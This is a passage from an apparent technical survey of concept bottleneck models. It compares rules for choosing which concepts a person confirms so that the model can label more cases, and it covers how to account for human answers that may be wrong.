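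The order changes if a block takes twice as long to check as a row, a setting that Skirzyński and colleagues tested. The block's score is then proportional to 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 and the row's to 0.3, so the row comes first. Checking takes 2.4 units of time on average when it starts with the row, compared with 2.6 when it starts with the block.

#### Stopping rules and guarantees

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues also choose concepts one at a time and recompute after each answer, but their answers come from a concept detector instead of a person. They stop when the Gibbs error is low enough. With two labels, this rule amounts to an abstention band, since leaving the band at τ = 0.1 means the Gibbs error has fallen below 0.18.

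They prove that for a fixed number of questions, their greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the value of the best possible strategy. Value here measures how well the answers separate cases with different diagnoses, and their rule weights possible answers differently than the variance gain does. The proof therefore doesn't apply to Algorithm 1, and Joren and colleagues give no such guarantee for it. The proof also isn't directly about coverage.

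### When a batch is still better

Joren and colleagues designed their rule to work offline, so nobody has to be on call while the model runs. A clinic might run the model overnight and give a dermatologist a list of questions in the morning. The sequential version needs someone to answer a question, wait for the system to recompute, and then perhaps answer another.

The wait between questions hardly matters if the system recomputes at once. But if the person has to reopen the case on another day for each new question, the reopening can take more time than asking fewer questions saves. Suppose opening a Sudoku board takes 60 seconds and checking a rule takes 10. For the board with the doubtful block and row, checking both in one batch takes 80 seconds. Asking one question at a time takes an average of 76 seconds in one sitting, but 112 if the person has to open the board separately for each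 question.

A batch also makes it easier to divide the work. One specialist can check the vessels on every lesion while an assistant checks the pigmentation, and neither has to wait for the other. In a sequential procedure, the second question on a lesion may depend on the first answer, so two people checking the same lesion must work in turn.

The pooled budget is a separate advantage that developers can combine with recomputed gains. After each answer, the system would update that case, remove it from the pool if it has left the band, and choose the highest remaining gain in the batch. In the example with case A and the second case, this would produce 0.96 labels on average from two questions, more than twice as many as the printed algorithm. It would still do worse than a limit of one question per case, which produces 1.2, because when concept 3 is absent, concept 2 has the highest updated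 gain. The system would therefore ask its second question about case A, where the answer can no longer lead to a label.

Clinics that can't recompute after every answer could work in rounds. The dermatologist answers one question about each selected lesion, the system recomputes overnight, and the next day the dermatologist gets a new question only about the lesions still inside the band. This keeps most of the convenience of a batch and avoids asking a second question about a lesion that the first answer already settled.

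## Other selection rules and where greedy choice fails

The greedy rule of Joren and colleagues is one of several ways to choose a question. Most of the others come from research on models that label every case, so their tests measure accuracy after a given number of corrections rather than coverage at a target accuracy.

### Random choice and uncertainty

The usual baseline is to choose concepts at random. Joren and colleagues compared it with their greedy rule on the flycatcher bird dataset. At τ = 0.05 and with a budget of 20%, coverage was 63.5% with random choice and 84.6% with the greedy rule.

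A simple improvement is to ask about the concept whose probability q_k is closest to 0.5. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) tested this rule on CUB in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. Halving the error took 12 corrections with it, compared with 43 when concepts were chosen at random.

The uncertainty rule's advantage over random choice was smaller when the person settled a whole group of related concepts at once, such as all the wing colours. Halving the error then meant settling 11 of the 28 groups with random choice and 7 with the uncertainty rule. This is probably closer to the saving in practice, since a person who looks at a wing sees its colour and doesn't need a separate question about each possible colour.

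The uncertainty rule does not take the label into account. In case A, it ranks concepts 1 and 3 equally because both have a probability of 0.6, although the variance gain of concept 3 is almost 12 times that of concept 1.

Shin and colleagues also ranked concepts by the detector's actual error, |q_k − c_k|. Nobody can use this rule in practice because it requires the true values, but it did exceptionally well on every dataset, so better rules may still be possible.

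### Expected change in the label

As before, let ȳ be the current label probability, and let u and v be the label probabilities if concept k turns out to be present or absent. Shin and colleagues tested three scores that take the label into account. For two labels and a model that uses uncertainty propagation, they are:

- contribution: q_k · |u − v|, leaving out a constant factor
- expected change: q_k · KL(u‖ȳ) + (1 − q_k) · KL(v‖ȳ)
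- expected drop in uncertainty: H(ȳ) − q_k · H(u) − (1 − q_k) · H(v).

H is the entropy, −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The third formula has the opposite sign in the paper, which would put the least useful concept first, but the accompanying text makes the intended order clear.

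The contribution score has no factor of 1 − q_k, so a concept that the detector is 99% sure is present can rank first. With grouped questions on CUB, this score did no better than random choice.

The other two scores are equal under uncertainty propagation. Because ȳ is then the weighted average of u and v, the expected change equals the expected drop in entropy, which is the mutual information between the concept and the label. The two scores can differ if the detectors' probabilities go directly into f, as they did in some of Shin and colleagues' experiments.

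Mutual information and the variance gain both measure how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the label, but mutual information uses entropy, which gives more weight to moving a probability from, say, 0.95 to 0.99. On SkinCon, a dataset of skin conditions, the expected-change score did best, although its lead over random choice was smaller than the uncertainty rule's lead on CUB.

These scores also take more computation. The uncertainty rule needs one run of the front-end model, while the expected-change scores need 2m + 2 model runs for m concepts. Shin and colleagues found that random choice could outperform the other rules if human answers were very cheap compared with computing. They consider this case hypothetical because an expert's time normally costs far more than running a neural network.

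### Adding uncertainty, influence and cost

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a rule called CooP, which scores each concept by a weighted sum:

w₁ · H(q_k) + w₂ · |q_k·u + (1 − q_k)·v − ȳ| − w₃ · γ_k.

The three terms stand for the detector's uncertainty, the concept's influence on the label, and the cost of asking. Developers scale each term between 0 and 1 and tune the weights on validation data.

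With uncertainty propagation, CooP's second term is always zero because the average of the two possible results equals the current label probability, so CooP would rank concepts only by uncertainty and cost. Chauhan and colleagues put the probabilities directly into f. Their term is therefore not zero, but it measures how curved f is rather than how much the label depends on the concept.

Taking the absolute value of each change before averaging solves this:

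q_k · |u − ȳ| + (1 − q_k) · |v − ȳ| = 2q_k(1 − q_k) · |u − v|.

This is twice the score that Skirzyński and colleagues use for Sudoku, before they divide it by the cost. Their score therefore ranks concepts by the average size of the change in the label probability, whereas the variance gain ranks them by the average square of that change.

When the terms are added, a concept with no effect on the label still gets full credit for uncertainty if its probability is 0.5, so CooP could ask which arm a lesion is on. Multiplying the terms avoids this.

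Chauhan and colleagues tested CooP on CUB and two X-ray datasets, CheXpert (chest) and OAI (knee). It beat random choice and a fixed order of questions on all three. The size of the gain is unclear, because the abstract reports 5–10% over competitive baselines after five questions, while the results section reports 20–25% over any fixed order. On CUB, uncertainty and influence each beat the fixed order when used alone, and combining them did better still.

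For CheXpert, the researchers consulted domain experts and assigned costs of 1, 3 and 10 to concepts that were very easy, moderately difficult and very difficult to judge. CooP performed better at the same total cost when it took each concept's cost into account.

These experiments simulated human answers using the dataset, which gives every bird of a species the same concept values. In one example, CooP asked about the wing shape of a bird whose wings were closed and the colour under its tail, which was in shadow. A person looking at the photograph might have been unable to answer, so the experiment may overstate the benefit of asking about the concepts the detector finds hardest.

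### A fixed order of questions

A fixed order uses the same list of questions for every case. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the list one concept at a time. Each step adds the concept i with the highest value of

I(c_i; y) − (average of I(c_i; c_j) over the concepts j already on the list),

where I is mutual information. The first term favours concepts that say a lot about the label, and the second penalises repetition. If "red breast" is already on the list, "red chest" adds almost nothing, so a concept such as beak shape comes next.

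Their model has several front-end models, each trained on a different number of concepts from the start of the list. On CUB, after a person had corrected the first 16 concepts, accuracy was 88.7% with the front-end model trained on those 16 and 83.0% with the one trained on all 112.

On three datasets, correcting concepts in this order raised accuracy faster than correcting them in random order. Chen and colleagues did not compare this order with a rule that adapts to each case. On CUB, ranking concepts by the size of their weights in an ordinary front-end model gave nearly the same order and results, so developers may not need the special formula.

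The result on CelebA, a dataset of faces, looks doubtful. The label was "Attractive", which is also the first concept in the published ranking. If the experiment used that ranking, the first correction revealed the label, which would explain why accuracy was nearly perfect after three corrections.

Chen and colleagues also claim that the expected number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts, m. To prove this, they divide the list into levels, each r times as long as the one before, and assume that the chance of needing a level shrinks by a constant factor from one level to the next. Logarithmic growth requires that factor to be 1/r, so if the levels double in length, the chance has to halve each time. The factor they fitted on CUB was 0.96, and the fit was poor. With doubling levels, their formula would then make the expected number of checks grow as m^0.95, which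 is almost linear.

A fixed order is still convenient because it needs no computation when a case arrives, and staff can learn it as a checklist. But every case gets the same first question, even when the detector already predicts the answer with high confidence.

### Learning which question to ask

Developers can also train a model to choose the questions. Chauhan and colleagues tested a 2018 method that uses reinforcement learning to decide which feature to acquire next. On CheXpert it did no better than random choice. On OAI it slightly outperformed CooP, but only after the first few questions. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the uneven results partly to how much data the method needs. CooP has only a few weights to tune, and on CUB it reached its best performance with less than 20% of the validation data.

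*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2023) trains the selection policy together with a concept embedding model. Training simulates corrections, so the model learns which concepts to ask about and how to use the answers. This ties the policy to one model, so a developer who already has independently trained detectors and a logistic front-end model would have to start again.

In 2025, Shen and colleagues proposed adaptive test-time intervention, which approximates the front-end model with a sum of small decision trees and uses the trees to find the concepts that matter for a given case. Trees can represent combinations of concepts, which scoring concepts one at a time may miss.

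### Case B: squared and absolute scores disagree

In case A, the squared and absolute scores both select concept 3. Case B has the same front-end model and threshold (τ = 0.1), but the detectors return q = (0.5, 0.5, 0.95). The label probability is 0.863, so the model abstains.

| Concept | If present | If absent | Squared score | Absolute score | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.910 | 0.815 | 0.0022 | 0.024 | 0.010 |
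| 2 | 0.950 | 0.775 | 0.0076 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.887 | 0.405 | 0.0110 | 0.023 | 0.031 |

The squared score picks concept 3, although neither answer takes the case out of the band. There is a 5% chance that concept 3 is absent, in which case the label probability would fall from 0.863 to 0.405. Concept 3 ranks first because squaring gives this unlikely but large change a lot of weight, even though the change moves the case towards the middle of the band.

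The absolute score and mutual information both select concept 2. Concept 2 has a 50% chance of being present, and if it is, the label probability rises to 0.950 and the model gives a label.

This doesn't make the absolute score better in general, since neither score depends on where the band is. A developer who cares only about coverage could instead rank concepts by the chance that the answer moves the case out of the band. In case B, that chance is 50% for concepts 1 and 2 and zero for concept 3.

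#### The best first question may look weak

Concepts 1 and 2 are no longer equal if the person can answer a second question. Suppose the system recomputes after each answer and stops as soon as it can give a label.

If the person starts with concept 2 and it is absent, no further answers can take the case out of the band. Starting with concept 2 gives a 50% chance of a label, however many questions the person answers.

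If the person checks concept 1 first and it is present, the label probability is 0.910 and the model gives a label. If concept 1 is absent, the person checks concept 2. If concept 2 is present, the label probability is 0.930 and the model gives a label. The total chance that the model gives a label is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

Asking about concept 1 first gives the most coverage, although the squared score and mutual information both rank it last. The labels are less accurate on average, at 91.7% compared with 95.0% when the person starts with concept 2, but each still has a better than 90% chance of being right. As with the second answer in case A, the extra coverage comes partly from not asking further questions. When concept 1 is present, the model labels the case without checking concept 2, whose absence would put the case back inside the band.

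### When single questions seem worthless

One-step scores fail completely when the label depends on two concepts together and neither is informative alone. Suppose a form is valid only if the applicant has ticked exactly one of two boxes. Under this exclusive-or rule, the label is 1 if exactly one concept is present and 0 otherwise.

Suppose each box has a 50% chance of being ticked. The label probability is then 0.5. If a person confirms that the first box is ticked, the form is valid only if the second is empty, which has a 50% chance. If the first box is empty, the second must be ticked, which also has a 50% chance. So u and v are both 0.5, and the squared score, absolute score and mutual information are all zero. Confirming the second box instead gives the same result.

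The two answers together determine the label. Skirzyński and colleagues' sequential procedure would not get both, because it stops when no single remaining concept would change the label probability. The form would go to full review, although two quick checks would have been enough.

A logistic front-end model can't represent this rule. Its score is w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + a, and the score must be positive exactly when the form is valid:

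- with both boxes empty, a < 0
- with one box ticked, w₁ + a > 0 and w₂ + a > 0
- with both ticked, w₁ + w₂ + a < 0.

Adding the two conditions in the second line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2a > 0. Since a is negative, w₁ + w₂ + a is also positive, which contradicts the third line.

With logistic regression, a concept with a non-zero weight always changes the label probability, so its score is zero only if the detector already gives the concept a probability of 0 or 1. Exact zeros of this kind are therefore a problem for more flexible front-end models, such as decision trees and neural networks. Developers can avoid them by adding "exactly one box is ticked" as a separate concept, which also replaces two questions with one.

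### When greedy choice is nearly optimal

In 2011, Golovin and Krause introduced adaptive submodularity, a condition under which greedy choice has a performance guarantee. It is a form of diminishing returns for decisions that depend on earlier answers.

Let the value of a set of answers be whatever the developer wants to maximise, and let Δ(k | A) be the average increase in value from asking about concept k when the person has already given the answers A. The guarantee needs two conditions:

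1. Another question never lowers the value on average, so Δ(k | A) ≥ 0.
2. A question never becomes more useful after further answers, so Δ(k | A) ≥ Δ(k | A′) whenever A′ contains all the answers in A and possibly more.

If both hold and every question takes the same effort, always asking the question with the largest Δ achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the value of the best strategy with the same number of questions. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues proved the same bound for their greedy rule.

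Coverage with a threshold, where the value is 1 if the label probability is outside the band and 0 if it is inside, can violate both conditions. The first condition fails in case A, where a second answer can move the label probability back into the band. Stopping at the first label prevents this.

The second condition can fail even with stopping. In the exclusive-or example, the first answer adds nothing, but the second is certain to produce a label. The same can happen with logistic regression. If q₃ in case B is 0.8 instead of 0.95, no single answer takes the case out of the band, so every question has zero value. But once a person confirms that concept 3 is present, a question about concept 2 has a 50% chance of producing a label.

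A rule based only on the chance of leaving the band would rank the three questions equally here, whereas the variance gain picks concept 3 and then concept 2. This gives a 40% chance of a label, the best possible result with two questions. But the variance gain doesn't satisfy the second condition either, because in case A the gain for concept 2 rises if concept 3 is absent.

Without these conditions the guarantee no longer applies, but greedy choice may still work well. Suppose a person must keep checking the rules of a Sudoku board until one fails or all of them hold. Asking first about the rule with the highest (1 − q_k) / γ_k then minimises the expected total γ of the questions asked. This follows from comparing two neighbouring questions, i and j. The expected total for the pair is γ_i + q_i·γ_j if i comes first and γ_j + q_j·γ_i if j comes first. The first is smaller exactly when (1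 − q_i) / γ_i is larger than (1 − q_j) / γ_j.

Researchers can also choose a different measure of value. The exclusive-or example has four combinations of ticked and empty boxes, and four pairs of these combinations have different labels. Learning whether the first box is ticked rules out two combinations and leaves only one such pair, so a score that counts the pairs ruled out would increase after the first question. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues' guarantee relies on a measure of this general kind.

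### Looking further ahead

The direct remedy is to consider several questions at a time. Let V_n be the best achievable chance of a label with n questions left. If the case is already outside the band, V_n is 1. If it is inside and no questions are left, V_0 is 0. Otherwise,

V_n = max over k of [q_k · V_{n−1}(k present) + (1 − q_k) · V_{n−1}(k absent)].

This calculation finds the 75% strategy in case B. In the exclusive-or example, it finds that two questions are certain to produce a label.

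The number of label probabilities to compute grows quickly. A search d steps deep has C(m, d) sets of d concepts, each with 2^d possible combinations of answers.

| Steps | 17 concepts | 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 224 |
| 2 | 544 | 24,864 |
| 3 | 5,440 | 1,823,360 |

If the system estimates each label probability from 100 draws, choosing the first question for one case takes about 2.5 million runs of f with a two-step search over 112 concepts, and 182 million with a three-step search. Planning every question to the end is harder still, because each concept can be unknown, present or absent. With m concepts there are 3^m situations to consider, or about 129 million for 17 concepts and more than 10⁵³ for 112.

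Skirzyński and colleagues use a form of look-ahead in their robots benchmark, where the model labels every case. They score a whole set of concepts S by its responsiveness, the chance that the answers would change the predicted label:

resp(S) = Σ_a p(a | S) · 1[ŷ ≠ ŷ^a].

Here ŷ is the current label, a runs over the possible combinations of answers, ŷ^a is the label after the answers in a, and the bracketed term is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. In the exclusive-or example, each box alone has a responsiveness of 0, but the pair has 0.5. For selective prediction, a developer could replace "the label changes" with "the label probability leaves the band".

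This version chooses all the questions in advance, so it suits clinics that work in batches, but it cannot stop early. In case B, if a person answers questions about both concepts 1 and 2 before the system recomputes, the chance of producing a label is 50%. Asking the questions one at a time, starting with concept 1, raises it to 75%.

A two-step search is usually fast enough with logistic regression, because each run of f takes very little time, while each question may take a clinician a minute or more. If there are many concepts, developers can restrict the search to a shortlist. They should base the shortlist on the detectors' uncertainty, because one-step scores would leave out the concepts that look-ahead is meant to find, such as the two boxes on the form.

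A deeper search also depends more heavily on the model's probabilities. It multiplies the detectors' estimates along each sequence of answers, and any dependence between concepts that the model ignores affects every step. The plan in case B tolerates a moderate error in these probabilities. If q₃ should be 0.92 instead of 0.95, confirming concept 1 alone no longer produces a label, but a follow-up question about concept 3 usually does. The chance of a label within two questions is then 71%, compared with 50% when starting with concept 2.

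## Handling answers that may be wrong

The basic method treats every answer as correct. In case A, where the detector gives concept 3 a probability of 0.6, the answer "present" raises the label probability from 0.759 to 0.925, so the model gives a label at τ = 0.1. That label is justified only if the person is nearly always right.

### Updating with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the detector's probability with the person's answer and takes the person's error rate into account. Let r₁ be the chance that the person says "present" when the concept is present, and r₀ the chance that they say "absent" when it is absent. After the answer "present", the concept's probability is

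Pr(c_k = 1 | "present") = q_k·r₁ / [q_k·r₁ + (1 − q_k)(1 − r₀)].

After the answer "absent", it is

Pr(c_k = 1 | "absent") = q_k(1 − r₁) / [q_k(1 − r₁) + (1 − q_k)·r₀].

Suppose the person is right 80% of the time in both situations. Among 100 lesions like case A, concept 3 is present on 60 and absent on 40. The person says "present" for 48 of the 60 and, wrongly, for 8 of the 40. The concept is therefore present on 48 of these 56 lesions, a probability of 0.857. The label probability becomes

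0.857 × 0.925 + 0.143 × 0.510 = 0.866,

so the model should still abstain. The basic method would label all 56 lesions with a stated confidence of 92.5% and be right on only 86.6% of them. For a single "present" to take case A out of the band, the person would have to be right at least 91% of the time.

Estimating the two rates separately is worthwhile because some people err mostly in one direction. A cautious clinician might report irregular vessels on 95% of the lesions that have them, but also on 30% of those that don't. If the detector's probability is 0.6, an answer of "present" from this clinician raises it only to 0.826, while "absent" lowers it to 0.097.

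The formula assumes that, for a given true value of the concept, the person's errors are independent of the detector's. A blurred photograph can break this assumption by causing both to err. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time on images where the detector is uncertain. In case A, the answer "present" then gives concept 3 a probability of 0.736 and the label a probability of 0.816. Most questions are about these images, so developers should measure people's error rates on them rather than on a random sample.

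An unreliable answer also has a lower gain. If the person is right with probability r_k whatever the true value, and says "present" with probability π_k, the variance gain becomes

Gain = [q_k(1 − q_k)(2r_k − 1)]² / [π_k(1 − π_k)] · (u − v)².

With r_k = 1, this is the earlier formula. With r_k = 0.8, the gain of concept 3 in case A falls from 0.0415 to 0.0145, about the same as the gain of concept 2 with a perfect answer. With r_k = 0.5, the gain of concept 3 is zero because the person's answer is no better than chance.

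### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Skirzyński and colleagues compared answers from a simulated expert with answers from the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the robots task, in which a model labels every robot from its body parts. The expert was right 80% of the time on every concept, and the language model's overall accuracy was about the same. Each answer replaced the detector's output. With the expert's answers, the standard bottleneck model recovered on average 42% of the gain from perfect answers, compared with 11% with the language model's answers.

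The 11% combines results for the true concepts and the discovered concepts. The language model's answers slightly lowered accuracy with the true concepts, from 84.5% to between 83.5% and 83.9% depending on the budget, but raised it with the discovered concepts, from 77.6% to between 80.3% and 80.7%.

The language model's errors were mainly about the knees, the concept that most often needed correction. It was right about them only half of the time, even though it was given images of the robots at a much higher resolution than the detectors were. To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers swapped the two sources' answers about knees. They kept all the other answers the same and corrected the same concepts for the same robots. The table shows the accuracy with the true concepts.

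| Source of the answers | Up to one concept | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Language model, with the expert's answers about knees | 88.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Expert, with the language model's answers about knees | 84.0% | 83.6% | 84.0% |

Exchanging the two sources' answers about one concept almost exactly swapped their accuracies, while exchanging their answers about any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The result was less clear with the discovered concepts, where the two mixed sources scored almost the same when they could correct up to three concepts.

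The first row also shows that accuracy fell as the expert answered more questions. A likely reason is that the first question was often about knees, where an expert who is right 80% of the time improves on the detector. Later answers overwrote concepts that the detectors already detected well.

Bayes' rule would limit this damage. If a detector gives a concept a probability of 0.95 and the expert says "absent", the updated probability is 0.826, so the concept is still more likely present than absent. If the language model is equally likely to say the robot has knees whether or not it does, the rule leaves the detector's probability unchanged.

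The simulated expert is also idealised, because real people do not make errors at the same rate on every concept. A clinician who is excellent at judging colour but poor at judging vessels could match the simulated expert's overall accuracy and still be much less useful.

### Answers with a stated confidence

People can often tell which of their answers are doubtful. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Barker and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when people can express that doubt to a model.

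One study simulated uncertain answers about chest X-rays and handwritten digits by moving the supplied concept values away from 0 and 1. Models trained only on 0s and 1s benefited much less from these corrections. Training on uncertain values restored some of the benefit, although too much uncertainty in training did harm. Uncertainty propagation avoids part of this problem because the front-end model still receives only 0s and 1s, and the uncertainty goes into the weights.

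The researchers then used the confidence ratings in CUB, a bird dataset whose annotators marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Nobody had recorded what probability "probably" stood for, and the value the researchers assumed sometimes changed the model's accuracy greatly. A single rating also doesn't show which options the annotator was unsure about. An annotator may be sure that a beak isn't rounded but unsure whether it is dagger-shaped or merely pointed. Spreading the doubt over every beak shape made the corrections considerably less useful.

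Developers can measure how often answers with each rating are right instead of guessing what the ratings mean. Suppose "definitely" answers are right 95% of the time, "probably" answers 80% and "guessing" answers 55%. In case A, a "present" answer on concept 3 then leads to a label probability of 0.911, 0.866 or 0.779, respectively, so the model gives a label only if the person rates the answer "definitely".

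#### How well people state probabilities

Collins and colleagues also collected more detailed answers by asking 89 people to describe two bird photographs each. For each of the 28 groups of concepts, participants selected the values they thought plausible and dragged a bar to set a probability for each value. This gave 4,984 answers.

On average, the participants' low probabilities were too low and their high probabilities too high. The most common values were 0 and 100. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. The overall results make the participants look somewhat better than they were because they include many correct zeros for rare colours such as purple. However, the reference values were averages for the species, so some answers that seem wrong may accurately describe a particular photograph.

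When Collins and colleagues gave people's stated probabilities to concept embedding models, some corrected a wrong label and others made a right label wrong. The system therefore needs to calibrate these probabilities before using them. Platt scaling, which is used to calibrate models, could also work for people if there are enough past answers to fit it.

### Learning when to ask a fallible expert

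Another approach trains the model to predict when a person will do better than the detector. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) lets each concept detector answer "present" or "absent", or defer to a person. The label predictor can defer too.

The aim is to minimise a loss added up over all the concepts and the label. For each of these:

- if the model answers, the loss is 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right
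- if the model defers, the loss is λ, plus 1 when the person is wrong.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the cost of asking. A detector that gives concept k a probability of q_k expects to be right with probability max(q_k, 1 − q_k). If the person is right with probability r_k, deferring has the lower expected loss when

r_k − max(q_k, 1 − q_k) > λ.

With r_k = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, the model would defer a concept whose probability is 0.6 but not one whose probability is 0.75. Training can't minimise this loss directly, so the researchers use a smoother substitute and prove that, under certain conditions, minimising it also minimises the original loss. One condition is that the concept detectors and the label predictor are trained independently.

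The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs labeled by people. The 16 concepts could not distinguish some classes, such as deer and cats. With λ = 0 and perfect answers about concepts, the system was 98.4% accurate, and the model labeled 81.6% of the images itself. Accuracy was 91.9% when the model could defer only labels and 90.7% when it could defer only concepts.

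The CUB test is more relevant to fallible answers. The researchers simulated errors in people's concept answers using the annotators' recorded uncertainty, but assumed that people always knew the species. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and deferring concepts was no better than deferring only the label. When λ was 0.05 or less, the model deferred nearly every label, so the near-perfect label accuracy came from the simulated people.

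The method has two weaknesses for selective prediction with confirmation. The loss weights every concept equally, whether or not the concept affects the label. The person's answer also replaces the detector's, even where the system has learned that the person is often wrong. Combining a learned estimate of r_k with Bayes' rule and the variance gain would address both weaknesses.

Pugnana and colleagues also assume a single expert and use the same penalty λ for a concept as for a label, though they acknowledge that concepts should be easier to judge.

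### A procedure for fallible answers

#### Estimate error rates for each concept

Before launch, developers can test people on images whose concept values a panel of specialists has agreed on. They should choose images the detector is uncertain about and count errors separately for each concept. If a person answers 50 questions about one concept and gets 40 right, the estimate of 80% accuracy is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction. With 200 questions, the uncertainty is about 5.5 points. If a clinic can't ask every clinician that many questions about each of 17 concepts, it could start with the concepts it expects to ask about most.

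If there is no panel, the rate at which people agree gives a rough estimate of their accuracy. Two people who are each right with probability r, and whose errors are independent, agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², so an agreement rate of 68% corresponds to an accuracy of 80%. People who share a misconception will agree more often, and this calculation will overstate their accuracy.

#### Hide the model's guess until the person has answered

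A person who sees the detector's guess may accept it without judging the image, in which case the answer adds no evidence. Suppose a screen shows "present" for concept 3 in case A, and the person accepts the displayed guess 30% of the time and otherwise judges the image with 80% accuracy. They say "present" for 86% of the lesions that have the concept and 44% of those that don't. After a "present" answer, the label probability is 0.820, compared with 0.866 if the screen had hidden the guess. An "absent" answer provides as much evidence as it would with the guess hidden, because the person gives it only after judging the image.

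*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people don't change the guesses a model shows them. Its two studies had 705 participants, who classified either emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or birds as one of two sparrow species. One group in each study saw the model's label and its guesses for six concepts, and could change the guesses.

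| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guesses that participants changed | 22% | 33% |
| Correct guesses that participants changed | 9% | 5% |
| Participants who never changed a guess | 36% | 35% |

So participants left most of the wrong guesses in place. The email concepts, such as time pressure, were more subjective than the birds' visible features, which may explain why people corrected fewer of them. But changing a guess was optional and the participants' main task was to choose the label, so someone might have noticed a wrong guess and ignored it. A direct question about one concept would probably get more attention, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often people would defer to a confirmation system.

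Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, in which 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with a model that was right on 70% of them. Participants agreed with the model's label 81.8% of the time when they changed none of the displayed concepts, and with its original label 65.6% of the time when they changed at least one.

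Furby and colleagues interpret the higher figure as a sign of too much trust. The causation could also be reversed, since people have more reason to change concepts when they already doubt the label. Across all the images, the participants were right 78.3% of the time. They agreed with the model on 77.5% of the images, compared with the roughly 61% expected if their errors had been independent of the model's. They may have deferred to the model, or the same images may have been hard for both. Either would violate the independence assumption behind the Bayesian update.

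Neither study asked the same concept questions with and without the model's guess, so the size of the effect is unknown. Showing people the concepts can help when they make the final decision. In the sparrow study, participants who saw the concepts but could not change them were 82% accurate, compared with 73% for those without the model's help. Concept confirmation, however, requires an independent answer, and hiding the guess has little downside. The system can show the guess after recording the answer, and ask the person to look again if the two strongly disagree.

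#### Offer "cannot tell"

Some concepts can't be seen in a particular image, such as a striped breast on a bird photographed from behind. For their sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues had to select photographs that showed all six concepts clearly. A clinic can't choose its patients' images this way. If people had to answer "present" or "absent" for a concept they couldn't see, the model would use their guesses as evidence.

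If the person answers "cannot tell", the system should keep the detector's probability, count the question against the budget and remove it from the list. It can then check whether answers to the remaining questions could still lead to a label. In case A they could not, because with concept 3 still at 0.6, the label probability is only 0.882 even if concepts 1 and 2 are both present. The lesion should therefore go to full review.

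#### Repeat or reassign doubtful questions

In case A, one "present" from a person who is right 80% of the time is not enough for the model to give a label. If a second person with the same accuracy also says "present", the probability of concept 3 rises to 0.96 and the label probability to 0.909, which is enough. This assumes the two people's errors are independent, so asking the same person again would be much less informative.

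The second question is worth asking only if the first answer is "present", because after "absent" a second answer cannot move the case out of the band. This policy takes an average of 1.56 answers per lesion and gives a 40% chance of a label. Asking the first person about concept 2 instead would give a 35% chance.

The clinic could also send the question directly to a specialist. If the specialist is right 95% of the time, a single "present" answer raises the label probability to 0.911, and the chance of a label is 59%. For lesions like this one, the specialist produces more labels for the same cost if their answer costs less than about 2.3 times as much as an assistant's.

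## Measuring the coverage gained on image tasks

Joren and colleagues tested their method on four image tasks and two synthetic ones. They used the datasets' concept labels as the confirmations, which simulates a person who never makes a mistake. For the bird images, each confirmation described the species rather than the individual photograph.

### Datasets, models and policies

| Dataset | Task | Concepts | Test cases | One case moves coverage by |
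|---|---|---|---|---|
| warbler | Is the bird a warbler? | 112 | 150 | 0.7 points |
| flycatcher | Is the bird a flycatcher? | 112 | 52 | 1.9 points |
| melanoma | Is the lesion a melanoma? | 17 | 70 | 1.4 points |
| skincancer | Is it melanoma or basal cell carcinoma? | 17 | 82 | 1.2 points |
| noisyconcepts25 | Synthetic, with the label formula of case A | 3 | 20,000 | under 0.01 points |
| noisyconcepts75 | The same, with noisier concepts | 3 | 20,000 | under 0.01 points |

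The test sizes for the four image tasks are inferred from the published percentages. For example, every coverage figure for warblers is a multiple of 1/150, which suggests a test set of 150 photographs. The researchers describe using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, which would leave about 1,200 bird photographs and 123 lesions for testing. They discarded some lesions to balance the classes, which probably explains the smaller skin test sets, but the small bird test sets are harder to explain.

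They compared three models. The first is an end-to-end network that predicts the label from image features without using concepts. The second, the baseline, is an independently trained bottleneck model with logistic regression as its front-end model f. The third uses the same concept detectors and f but adds uncertainty propagation. All three use features from InceptionV3, an image network from 2016, so a newer network might change the results.

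The two policies for choosing which concepts to confirm are the greedy rule and random selection. The confirmation budgets are 0, 10, 20 and 50%.

### What τ and the percentages count

The tables list coverage at τ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. The results don't fit the natural reading of these values as the edges of an abstention band. On flycatchers at τ = 0.1, the baseline's coverage fell from 44.2% without confirmation to 38.5% with random confirmation and a 10% budget, which can't happen with a fixed band.

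The figures fit much better if τ stands for an accuracy target, so that "coverage at τ = 0.05" means the highest coverage at which the observed accuracy was at least 95%. Joren and colleagues called these values "performance thresholds" in an earlier version of the paper, released in 2023. The synthetic data allow a direct check because the correct label probabilities follow from the formula. The table gives the expected coverage on noisyconcepts25 without confirmation, assuming that noise replaces 25% of the concept values with coin tosses.

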